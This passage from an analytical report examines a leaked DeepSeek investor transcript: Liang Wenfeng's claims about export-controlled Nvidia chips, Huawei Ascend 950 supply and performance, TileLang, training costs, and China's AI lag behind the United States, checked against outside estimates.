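In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official made a more specific allegation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official did not explain how Washington knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek's own plans to build there make the location plausible, but they do not show which chips it used.

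Liang's remarks don't settle the matter. He measures what the Americans have in Blackwell systems and DeepSeek's own stock in H-equivalents. DeepSeek may have had few Blackwells, or it may have converted them into the older unit, as a laboratory with a mixture of chips easily could. If by noncompliant cards he meant cards that break American rules, the remark makes the officials' general claim more believable, but it doesn't confirm their numbers or their claim about how DeepSeek trained a particular model.

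### What a Chinese company could lawfully buy or rent

The export controls apply mainly to suppliers, so the question is whether a seller or data-centre operator could lawfully serve a Chinese customer, and the answer changed during 2026.

By the time Liang spoke, Washington had become slightly more willing to let China buy the H200, which is more capable than anything Nvidia could sell there without a licence but older than Blackwell. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), published on 15 January, set out conditions for licensing such chips. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the supplier ships to customers in the United States. The supplier must also show that the sales will not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country, and the applicant must list any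 remote users from China and seven other places. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

On 20 May, therefore, a supplier could lawfully send H200s to a company like DeepSeek only with a licence. Nvidia had begun shipping them under limited approvals by July, according to a report linked in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek's $71 Billion Boom Collides With an Awkward Nvidia Question* (2026). If shipments started then, the cards DeepSeek had received by May did not include newly licensed H200s. Those cards could still have been lawful, for instance if they were H20s sold under licence or chips that entered China before the rules covered them. The US government does not publish individual export licences, so outsiders can't check.

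Companies could not avoid the licence requirement by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. The requirement dated from November 2023, but some exporters had begun to wonder whether it still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration had folded part of it into a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. On 31 May 2026, eleven days after Liang's meeting, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, confirmed that the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says that suppliers need a licence for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself is located.

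The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) says the guidance closed an ambiguity left by the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026). Under the guidance, operators of genuine data centres who were otherwise following the rules could keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

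A Chinese laboratory could also rent chips, sending its work over the internet to a foreign company's data centre without importing any hardware. In May 2026 the rules placed no general licence requirement on this remote use, but a new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned customers. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was meant to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on shipping the hardware.

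| What a Chinese company might want | 20 May 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200s delivered to China | Supplier needs a licence, under the January conditions | Same, with limited shipments reported since July |
| Blackwell systems delivered to China | Supplier needs a licence | Supplier needs a licence |
| Either kind delivered to a subsidiary abroad | Supplier needs a licence, though some exporters were unsure | Supplier needs a licence, as BIS confirmed on 31 May |
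| Time on advanced chips in a foreign data centre | No general licence requirement | Supplier needs a licence if the centre provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies |

The November rule came out while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was briefly out of his job. His return raised the possibility that the government would withdraw the rule. Jing Yang, who runs The Information's Asia bureau, told Leong (2026) in the interview *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* that she had seen no sign of this. She added that Congress was working on a separate act.

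The rule may hurt DeepSeek less than laboratories that rent most of their compute. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had built all of its own clusters and would certainly build large ones in future. But renting abroad was the simplest lawful way for a company with plenty of cash to use more advanced chips than it could import, and DeepSeek now has much less chance of doing that if it needs to.

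### Supply since the leak

Liang expected large batches of Nvidia machines in the months after May. The best indication of what followed is Leong's summary of the interview with Yang, published on 4 December. According to the summary, DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese AI laboratory, now have more money than compute to spend it on, which matches what Liang had told the investors more than six months earlier. Yang's bureau has covered DeepSeek's fundraising closely, so the assessment carries some weight, but the summary includes no card count and doesn't show how many of the expected machines arrived.

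DeepSeek's cash has probably made the imbalance worse. The Information reported that the company was seeking a second round of 50 billion yuan, the same amount it raised in the first. DeepSeek can't spend much of that money on Huawei chips for now, since the research group Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 chip output to be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power.

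## What Liang said about replacing Nvidia with Huawei

In the transcript, Liang says that Huawei's 950 supernode can fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, a claim that made headlines, as in 快科技's *DeepSeek梁文锋：英伟达CUDA正自掘坟墓 华为可完全平替英伟达* (2026). He also says he would gladly spend all of DeepSeek's money on Nvidia cards. The two statements are compatible. He thinks Huawei's chips can do the same jobs as Nvidia's, but he expects to pay more for them and says Huawei can't make nearly enough.

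Liang's word for "replace" is *pingti* (平替), shopping slang for a cheaper product that does the same job as an expensive one. He expects Huawei's version to cost more, so he must have meant only that it does the same job.

### Why he thinks CUDA is losing its hold

Liang says that CUDA used to make Chinese chips hard to adopt, but that Nvidia's software advantage is disappearing quickly. He gives three reasons.

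One reason is that AI can now write code, and Liang thinks it could help recreate everything Nvidia offers. Another is TileLang, a programming language that makes chip code much shorter. The last is about hardware: Nvidia's AI chips grew out of graphics cards for video games, and CUDA has to work on both. That made sense when AI was the smaller market. Now that AI is the larger one, Liang expects Nvidia and everyone else to design chips for AI alone, and he sees no reason to tie those chips to CUDA.

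Some evidence supports the claim about AI. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes using AI to develop the software that trains models, including versions for Huawei's Ascend chips. Those versions handled models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion. A model with a billion parameters fits on a single card, but training a large one takes thousands. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) addresses a problem closer to DeepSeek's own. Its AI tool, AuraKernel, times Ascend code and uses the results to tune it. The tool sped up some of the slowest steps in training the largest V4 model. In May, Liang told an investor that people still wrote all of DeepSeek's TileLang code, although the company had a project to get AI to do it.

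The argument about gaming cards is weaker. Nvidia's customers stay because of the programs and tools they already have, which would still be useful if Nvidia stopped making gaming cards. Huawei's own design is also evidence against the argument. Epoch AI notes that earlier Ascend chips applied each instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, which saves space on the chip but is hard to program. The 950 adds hardware for CUDA's approach, in which a programmer writes instructions for one small unit of work, called a thread, and the chip runs a great many threads side by side. Huawei gave up space for this even as it made the chip smaller, so it probably thinks CUDA's approach still matters.

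Liang's optimism also depends on the export controls as much as on any change in software. He says that in a normal market, where he could buy Nvidia's cards, it would be hard for Chinese chips to replace them. They have a chance because companies can't get Nvidia's cards and have to make the alternative work. He says Nvidia is digging its own grave, which is a little unfair, since Washington, not Nvidia, restricted the sales.

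### What TileLang does

A kernel is a program that runs on the AI chip itself. Much of the work in an AI model's kernels is multiplying large grids of numbers, and *TileLang* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces its programming language with this example.

Suppose a chip has to multiply two grids of numbers, each 1,024 wide and 1,024 high. Its main memory can hold both but is slow to read, and the fast memory next to the calculating units is much smaller. The program therefore divides the answer into 64 square tiles, each 128 by 128, and computes them separately. For each tile, it copies a block of 4,096 numbers from each grid into fast memory, multiplies the two blocks, and adds the result to a running total. After 32 rounds the tile is finished, and the program copies it back to main memory.

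In TileLang, the programmer writes little more than these steps: copy, copy, multiply, repeat, copy back. Someone writing directly in CUDA also has to decide which thread handles which numbers, how to arrange the numbers so that threads don't interfere with each other, and how to fetch the next block while the chip is still multiplying the last one. TileLang's compiler, which translates the program into code for the chip, can make these decisions automatically, and an expert can override them.

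The last line of the example specifies which kind of chip the compiler should write code for. In principle, a company could move to a different chip by changing that line and keeping most of the program, once somebody has built a compiler that writes good code for the new chip. The 2025 paper reports results only for Nvidia and AMD hardware. Liang says building such a compiler is DeepSeek's main task on Huawei's cards. He expects the other problems to be fairly easy once TileLang works well there.

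An investor asked whether a simpler language would make the models run more slowly. Liang said it makes programmers much more efficient and slows the chip by 1 or 2 percent, which he finds acceptable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on that model, gives his claim some support. DeepSeek used TileLang for important kernels in both training and serving, and found them competitive in speed with handwritten CUDA code. That comparison doesn't show how much speed TileLang would lose on an Ascend.

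Liang exaggerates when he says that DeepSeek trained a model on Nvidia's cards without Nvidia's software. TileLang's compiler produces CUDA code for Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek's engineers were still using CUDA even though they no longer wrote much of it by hand. The transcript calls the model "V3", which is probably another error, because V3 came out before the TileLang paper. Liang may well have said V4.

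The transcript is also misleading about who developed the language. It has Liang saying that TileLang came from "our" company, but Phoenix Tech added a note correctly crediting a team at Peking University's computer science school. Six of the paper's eleven authors were at Peking University, four at Microsoft Research and one at Imperial College London. In its V4 report, DeepSeek says it "adopted" TileLang and works closely with its maintainers. Liang may have been speaking loosely about a project his staff contribute to, or the software may have transcribed him incorrectly.

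### Four cards for one, two years later

Liang says Huawei's 950 supernode can do everything Nvidia's GB300 can, with the same response times. He describes the gap in chips as "four times plus two years", meaning that it takes four Huawei cards to match one Nvidia card and that Huawei's cards come two years later. He dates the GB200 to the third quarter of 2024 and the 950 supernode to the third or fourth quarter of 2026, by which time he expects Nvidia to have something newer.

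The ratio depends on what the cards are doing. Huawei makes two versions of the 950 with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR is meant for reading a user's request, and the 950DT for work that needs faster access to memory, such as writing the answer. Epoch AI compares them with the B300, the Nvidia chip in a GB300 system. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.)

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
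|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in low-precision (4-bit) arithmetic | 2 petaflops | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Data moved to and from memory each second | 1.6 terabytes | 4 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
| Cards needed to match one B300 in arithmetic | 6.75 | 6.75 | 1 |
| Cards needed to match one B300 in memory speed | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Four to one is a reasonable average for the 950DT. It overstates Nvidia's advantage in work that depends mainly on memory, such as writing answers, and understates it in work that depends mainly on arithmetic, which includes most of training. Epoch AI also expects the gap in practice to be wider than the specifications suggest, because Nvidia's better software keeps its chips busier.

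Liang's two years are the gap between the chips' shipping dates. Epoch AI puts the gap at about four years, counting from when Nvidia first sold a chip as good as Huawei's. Huawei's 950DT moves data about as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but does about half as much arithmetic. The two estimates are compatible because Liang allows for the weaker chip by counting four Huawei cards against one from Nvidia. He doesn't say whether the gap will last, but Epoch AI expects it to. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. Nvidia's lead in raw speed per chip should grow from about 7 times now to 17.5 times in 2027.

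In TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*, Xu Zhijun, one of the executives who take turns chairing Huawei, says foreign firms may build better individual chips but cannot build a supernode like Huawei's. The Atlas 950, the supernode Liang was probably describing, can link 8,192 cards, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack. If four Huawei cards match one Nvidia card, it would do the work of about 28 of those racks.

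Any chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei connects 64 cards in a rack, 16 racks in a larger group and eight groups in the whole system, so data travelling between distant cards shares links with other traffic and may be delayed. DeepSeek's models could suit this arrangement fairly well, because engineers can spread the models' specialised parts across many cards and the messages between those parts are small. But Huawei hasn't published figures showing the system's end-to-end speed.

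The Atlas 950 was still months from its planned fourth-quarter release when Liang promised investors the same response times, so his promise was a forecast. He may have seen test results, since DeepSeek works closely with Huawei.

### What a replacement costs

Huawei has not announced a price for the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for a B300. These figures make it possible to check Liang's guess that Huawei's systems will cost 50 or 100 percent more.

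At Liang's ratio of four Huawei cards to one Nvidia card, replacing a $40,000 Nvidia card would cost $80,000, or 100 percent more. If the job depends on arithmetic, it takes 6.75 Huawei cards, which cost $135,000. That is nearly 240 percent more, above the 200 percent that Liang says wouldn't matter. If the job depends on memory speed, two Huawei cards are enough and the price is the same. His estimate is sensible for serving customers but optimistic for training models. Four Huawei cards also use more electricity than one Nvidia card, which is why he expects to retire Huawei's cards sooner.

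More recent figures help explain why Liang is so relaxed about price. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepSeek measured its service on Ascend 950s for two hours on 1 December and put revenue at about 118 yuan per card per hour. At that rate, DeepSeek would recover the price of a $20,000 card in about seven weeks. The real payback takes longer because this calculation leaves out the rest of the machine, the building, the electricity and the hours when few people use the service. Still, seven weeks is so far below Liang's usual ten months that DeepSeek could pay much more for the cards and still profit.

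### Sixteen thousand cards

Liang says the hardware and software of Chinese AI chips are fine, and the only problem is that factories can't make enough chips. He considers the 16,000 cards that Huawei allotted to DeepSeek equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series cards. That is enough to train a model of the current size but not the next one.

Liang's claim that he is buying the Huawei chips mainly to help Huawei's software is probably sincere, but it makes the purchase sound more selfless than it was. Each 950 does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, so 16,000 of them provide about as much computing power as 8,000 H100s. If DeepSeek's 20,000 H-equivalents were H100s or similar chips, Huawei's allotment would add 40 percent to the company's computing power. DeepSeek also gets a second supplier, which is useful because it can't count on Nvidia.

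Outside estimates of Huawei's output vary a good deal. Tom's Hardware reported a target of about 750,000 950PRs for 2026, which it said would probably not meet demand. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gave a plan for up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei puts two processor dies in each 950 and in the older 910C, so the plan comes to roughly 800,000 finished chips. Epoch AI's estimate is nearly twice that, at 1.5 million:

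- 750,000 950PRs
- 320,000 950DTs
- 430,000 910Cs

Epoch AI calculates that even the higher figure equals the computing power of only 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. DeepSeek's 16,000 cards are about 1.5 percent of the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

Liang doesn't say which part of the manufacturing process is holding Huawei back. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to have enough capacity for Huawei's processors by the end of that year. Epoch AI now says the scarce part is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American restrictions took effect, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. This shortage would explain why Huawei has two versions of the 950. The 950PR probably uses slower, more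 plentiful memory, which saves the fast kind for the 950DT. Huawei calls both kinds of memory its own, but Tom's Hardware noted that the company hadn't disclosed how it makes them.

Liang expects the shortage to last through 2028 but doubts that it will still be a problem in five years. Epoch AI is more pessimistic. It thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese-made fast memory, and it doesn't expect Huawei to catch up by 2030. Both forecasts could come true. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028 but at least 13 times what Huawei makes now. DeepSeek might then be able to buy all the Huawei cards it wanted while China as a whole still had far less computing power than the United States.

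Huawei is already renting out some of its scarce capacity abroad. Customers outside China have been able to rent clusters of Ascend 950s since 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The capacity offered abroad may be small, or Huawei may think that gaining foreign customers justifies making a few Chinese customers wait.

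### DeepSeek's models on Huawei's chips

The investors had good reason to doubt that Huawei's chips would work. DeepSeek had already tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and according to Epoch AI it couldn't complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. ChinaTalk says that training on Chinese chips drew more questions at the May meeting than any other subject.

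A partial success came soon afterwards. On 6 June, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported an announcement by the Shenzhen government that the team had post-trained the model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Post-training adjusts a finished model, for example to follow instructions or handle a particular subject. The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, which is harder than changing a few but still takes far less computing than training the model from scratch. *SLAI T-Rex* describes similar work on 910Cs, mostly with the smaller V4-Flash.

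DeepSeek then began publishing its own Ascend software. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that on 30 September the company released Ascend support for TileLang and five of its own software libraries. Liang had described this work in May, when he said DeepSeek only had to repeat on Huawei's cards what it had done on Nvidia's.

Leaving CUDA was a smaller job than its size might suggest. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the same month, says that most of the model's layers need just 15 kernels to read a request and 11 to write the answer. The four libraries it lists as supplying them were all in the Ascend release. A laboratory that mostly runs its own models can leave CUDA by rewriting a few dozen programs very well, which is much easier than rebuilding everything Nvidia offers. This doesn't help a company whose software depends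 on the rest.

On 1 December, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash for customers on Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported. The company said its own operations had proved that Ascend could provide AI services to the highest standard, according to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. In the two-hour sample that Faisal describes, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and answers to half of them began within 277 milliseconds.

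That is a fast service, but two hours chosen by DeepSeek can't show how reliable it is over months. The published code is better evidence than the figures because anyone with the same cards can run it and compare the results.

### The one-year forecast in December 2026

Liang told the investors that within a year the facts would change people's minds about Chinese chip software. That year ends in May 2027, and a little over six months in, his prediction is on track. DeepSeek is serving paying customers on Ascend 950s and has released the code for free.

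Experts still disagree about how good Huawei's software is. Shan and Patel call it "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027. Epoch AI says CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, is years behind and that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can. Its assessment came before DeepSeek's September release, which explains some of the difference. The rest may be because they are considering different users. DeepSeek has some of the best chip programmers in China and direct help from Huawei, so its success doesn't mean an ordinary company could switch without trouble.

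There is even less evidence that Huawei's cards can replace Nvidia's for training. Liang said DeepSeek couldn't count on them to train much larger models in 2026, though it might be possible in the following year or two. According to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026), DeepSeek now plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on the 950 in 2027. *Huawei Ascend 950DT* (Gerke) reports that DeepSeek is also planning a cluster of 950DTs that would draw about a gigawatt. Even if each card needed two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a gigawatt would power 500,000 of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so DeepSeek would have to build the cluster over several years or get a far larger share of Huawei's output than it has now.

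V5 would be the first real test of whether DeepSeek and Huawei have fixed what went wrong with R2. If the training run starts in the second half of 2027, Liang's year will be over before anyone knows the result.

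## How far behind the United States he put China, and why

During the question session, an investor asks whether a shortage of computing power will hold China back. Liang replies that the shortage is a fact, then gives five different estimates of the delay. In the copy of the transcript on Gelonghui, he says China is 12 months behind, then 12 to 18 months, then 6 to 12. He sums this up as two years, then as one to two years. His figure for computing power does not change. He says "we" did the work with a twentieth of what the Americans have.

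### One answer, several headlines

News outlets mostly picked one range and dropped the rest. Zhang wrote in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by about 12 to 18 months. In *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, Li (2026) merged two of the ranges into six to 18 months and applied the result to China's whole AI industry, while the headline kept only the upper end. Phoenix Tech gave 12 to 18 months in its opening summary and all the figures much further down. Trivium China's headline, *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026), gave the cause instead of a number. None of them led with two years, although that was Liang's own short version.

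Liang's "we" could mean DeepSeek or China, so Zhang and Li can both defend their wording. In *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, an annotated translation of Tencent Tech's version, Wu concludes that the figures are too inconsistent to date anything precisely. That is fair, but the figures make more sense if Liang was mixing up different kinds of delay.

One kind of gap is the time a Chinese model takes to match the quality of an American one. Another is the time between the two sides releasing the same sort of product, whatever its quality. A third is the age of the hardware, which may be the source of the "two years". Earlier in the same exchange, Liang had said that Huawei's cards were two years behind Nvidia's, and he could easily have reused the number when talking about models.

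The delay also depends on which American model he had in mind. He later says that a DeepSeek model with about 50 billion activated parameters should end up close to the models then available. He expects a much larger gap with a rival's bigger, unreleased model, which DeepSeek can't match at the sizes it can afford. The rival's name is lost in the transcription, but he probably meant Anthropic and its Mythos model. According to The Information, Mythos had just alarmed DeepSeek into raising money.

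Liang also says that, with current methods, Chinese models should be about as good as foreign ones within a year or two, and might be able to replace them in 2026. He adds that the result still wouldn't be AGI. This forecast is consistent with his description of a gap that looks very hard to close, because matching the models most people use is much easier than matching the best one in an American laboratory.

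Liang wants to cut the delay to six months and then three, but he gives no date. Zhang describes this as something DeepSeek hopes to do despite its limited access to chips, but in the transcript Liang expects to have more of them. He wants to go from a twentieth of the American computing power to "one part in several". If that means a fifth, DeepSeek would need four times as much as it has now, and more if the Americans keep expanding. Even then, he thinks China could overtake the United States only in selected areas. ChinaTalk likewise reads him as expecting America to stay ahead in capability for now, while China becomes the world's cheap mass producer of AI.

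### Why he blames computing power

Liang's argument starts with scaling, the observation that models improve as they get bigger and train on more data. He firmly believes in it and says that neither Chinese nor American models show any sign of reaching a ceiling. When people in Silicon Valley say that scaling has reached its limit, he replies that this may be true for them, but China is nowhere near that point. DeepSeek chose the size of its models based on what its chips could train, not because it thought that size was good enough.

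He then says that DeepSeek can't get the chips it needs to go further. He gives two reasons, which most headlines treated as one. Chinese companies can't buy enough cards, and they invest much less money than American ones. He mentions the $100 million pay packages that American laboratories have offered researchers, but says that salaries are still a small part of total spending, most of which goes on compute.

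Liang says there is almost no difference in talent between the two countries because both draw on the same group. Some Chinese researchers go abroad and others stay, more or less at random. He guesses that slightly more than half of the very cleverest leave. He concedes that researchers in China are somewhat weaker overall, but he blames that on compute too, because people with fewer chips run fewer experiments and so learn less. He concludes that every difference between the two countries, in talent, models and applications, is due to computing power.

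A shortage of chips plausibly leaves researchers less skilled, because much of the skill in training large models is knowing what will go wrong at a size nobody has tried before, and they can't learn that from published papers. The shortage would then have lasting effects, since a laboratory that received 100,000 cards would still need time to learn how to use them. But Liang says elsewhere that companies train people quickly and that talent shortages in a new industry last two or three years. If so, the missing experience should be a small part of the problem.

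He says China also makes its shortage worse by spreading its chips over too many companies. The United States has perhaps three laboratories building the largest models, while China has many more, all doing the same work. He expects the number to fall once companies discover that the profits are smaller than they hoped. He thinks two large companies and two small ones would be enough for a price war.

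Other Chinese developers had made similar complaints. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates a January discussion in which Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, spoke with other leading Chinese AI researchers. Lin said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute and could devote much of it to research, while Chinese ones used most of theirs to serve customers. He and Liang both had an interest in saying this, since a shortage of chips is a more comfortable explanation than a shortage of ideas, but they gave the same account despite being competitors.

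Liang's research plans fit less easily with the argument. He thinks the next great step is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning on the job as a new employee does, and he says the search for it uses hardly any chips. According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), DeepSeek calls this kind of work a "lucky dip", which anyone can try. If the next breakthrough needs ideas more than chips, the shortage explains why China is behind today but not why it should stay behind. Turning the idea into a product would still take a lot of chips, though, so the shortage could still hold China back.

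### What a twentieth amounts to

Liang doesn't say how much compute the Americans have, but if DeepSeek's 20,000 H-equivalents are a twentieth of it, the total is 400,000. The United States has several million such chips, so he must be comparing DeepSeek with a single leading laboratory.

For one laboratory, 400,000 is a reasonable order of magnitude but probably too low for May 2026. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta would have computing power equal to almost 600,000 H100s by the end of that year. The one-twentieth figure may describe an earlier period, when both sides had less computing power. Liang probably wasn't counting in H20s, because the American laboratory would then have had the equivalent of only 60,000 H100s, which is far too few.

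The gap between the two countries as a whole is smaller. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI clusters it tracked and China about 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. The ratio is rough because the data covered only a minority of the world's clusters and Chinese owners are often secretive. Liang complained that chips were scattered, which could make the gap between individual laboratories much larger. If three American laboratories shared five units of computing power and 12 Chinese ones shared one unit, each American laboratory would have 20 times as much as each Chinese one. If China had only three laboratories, each would have a fifth as much as its American counterpart, without any new chips.

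The example is artificial, because companies also use clusters for many other purposes and no country divides its chips equally. Still, merging laboratories could help those that remain about as much as quadrupling the supply of chips.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees the large number of Chinese laboratories as a strength. Gul contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones, any of which could upset the industry's economics. The argument has some merit, because a country with many laboratories can try more approaches, and one failure matters less. DeepSeek might never have existed if China had settled on three or four laboratories in 2022. But having many competitors helps much more with finding new methods and lowering prices than with training the largest possible model, which requires a great many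 chips in one place.

### The price of a model with 800 billion activated parameters

The 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s that Liang cited would cover only the training of a model with 800 billion activated parameters, not any research. Chinese models activate tens of billions. The 800 billion figure is his guess at the size of the American model, but readers can check whether the number of cards is plausible.

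A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per activated parameter for each token of text. With 800 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, that is 2.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. If each GB300 did two petaflops of useful work, well below its peak speed, 50,000 of them would finish in about four weeks. Training on twice as much text would take about eight weeks. Liang's figure is therefore reasonable for a laboratory that wants its model within a month or two.

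A laboratory with a quarter of the cards could still do the same job in four times as long, provided the model fitted in their memory. At half an H100 each, 200,000 Huawei cards have the computing power of 100,000 H100s. That is five times DeepSeek's stock, if its H-equivalents are H100s. DeepSeek could therefore in theory complete the four-week run in about five months, but it would have no cards left to serve customers or try anything else.

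A smaller model trained on the same amount of text in the same time needs proportionately fewer cards. The table scales down Liang's figures on that basis and uses Epoch AI's estimate of about $40,000 per Nvidia card. Only the card counts for the largest model are Liang's own, and the other figures are calculations.

| Activated parameters | Huawei 950s | Nvidia GB300s | Equivalent in H100s | Cost of the Nvidia cards |
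|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion, about DeepSeek's current size | 12,500 | 3,125 | 6,250 | $125 million |
| 150 billion | 37,500 | 9,375 | 18,750 | $375 million |
| 250 billion | 62,500 | 15,625 | 31,250 | $625 million |
| 800 billion | 200,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | $2 billion |

The results fit Liang's other remarks surprisingly well. He says Huawei's allotment of 16,000 cards is enough for a model of the current size but not the next one, and in the table, those models need 12,500 and 37,500 cards. A model with 150 billion activated parameters would occupy nearly all of DeepSeek's 20,000 H-equivalents. Liang hoped to start training one at the end of 2026 if things went well, or otherwise in 2027, by which time he expected to have many more cards.

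His claim about money is harder to reconcile with these figures. In Li and Wen's version, he says DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one of the largest models even if it spent all 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) from the first round. But 50,000 Nvidia cards would cost about $2 billion, and even if servers, networking, buildings and power doubled that, more than $3 billion would be left. Huawei's cards would cost about $4 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, or $8 billion if the other costs doubled that too, slightly more than DeepSeek raised.

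Liang's claim could still hold if it includes research. He says DeepSeek could force through a training run of that size but couldn't do enough research beforehand. Epoch AI has estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other preparatory work, not on the final training of the models it released. On the same assumptions as before, a laboratory that needed three times as much compute for experiments as for the final run, all at once, would need $16 billion for Nvidia systems. That would use up the first funding round and a second one of the same size. Serving the finished model would add to the cost, because each word would take about 16 times as much calculation as it does on DeepSeek's current models.

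So DeepSeek probably has the money for one very large training run, but not for the research programme that would make the run worthwhile. Getting the cards is the more immediate obstacle. Anyone supplying DeepSeek with 50,000 Blackwell chips would need an American licence. The alternative, 200,000 Huawei cards, would be nearly a fifth of the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### What outside measurements show

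Epoch AI published the most useful test of Liang's estimates in January 2026. It combines many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single score, then measures how long Chinese models take to match a score an American model has already reached. Since 2023, the delay had averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. This supports Liang's range of 6 to 12 months and makes 12 to 18 look pessimistic. Two years is well above the longest delay measured.

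In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a clear American lead when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost all of them. The difference was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. CAISI also found that one of the American models cost users 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, which counts against Liang's claim to the investors that China has a structural advantage in cost.

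CAISI belongs to the same department that runs the export controls, so it isn't a disinterested judge. V3.1 was also two generations old by the time the transcript leaked, so CAISI's results are weak evidence about V4. But they show that the gap depends on the task. A model can be close to the leaders in answering exam questions and much further behind in long practical work, which companies pay more for.

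Other analysts express the gap as a percentage, and on that measure it has nearly closed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing Chinese models 6 percent behind in June 2026, compared with 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. A model from Zhipu had reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents, so Liang's hope of overtaking the Americans in selected areas had already come true by the time the public read about it. By October, the gap was about 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

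A percentage gap is difficult to convert into months. If the leading models score 95 out of 100, a model that scores 92 is only about 3 percent behind. But the last few questions are usually the hardest, and if the leaders had been gaining a third of a point a month, that model would be nine months behind. A shrinking percentage gap can mean that China is catching up or that the test has become too easy to separate the best models, and both are probably partly true here.

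These measurements exclude models that American laboratories do not release. Liang considered such models the hardest to match, so the published figures probably understate the gap that worried him most.

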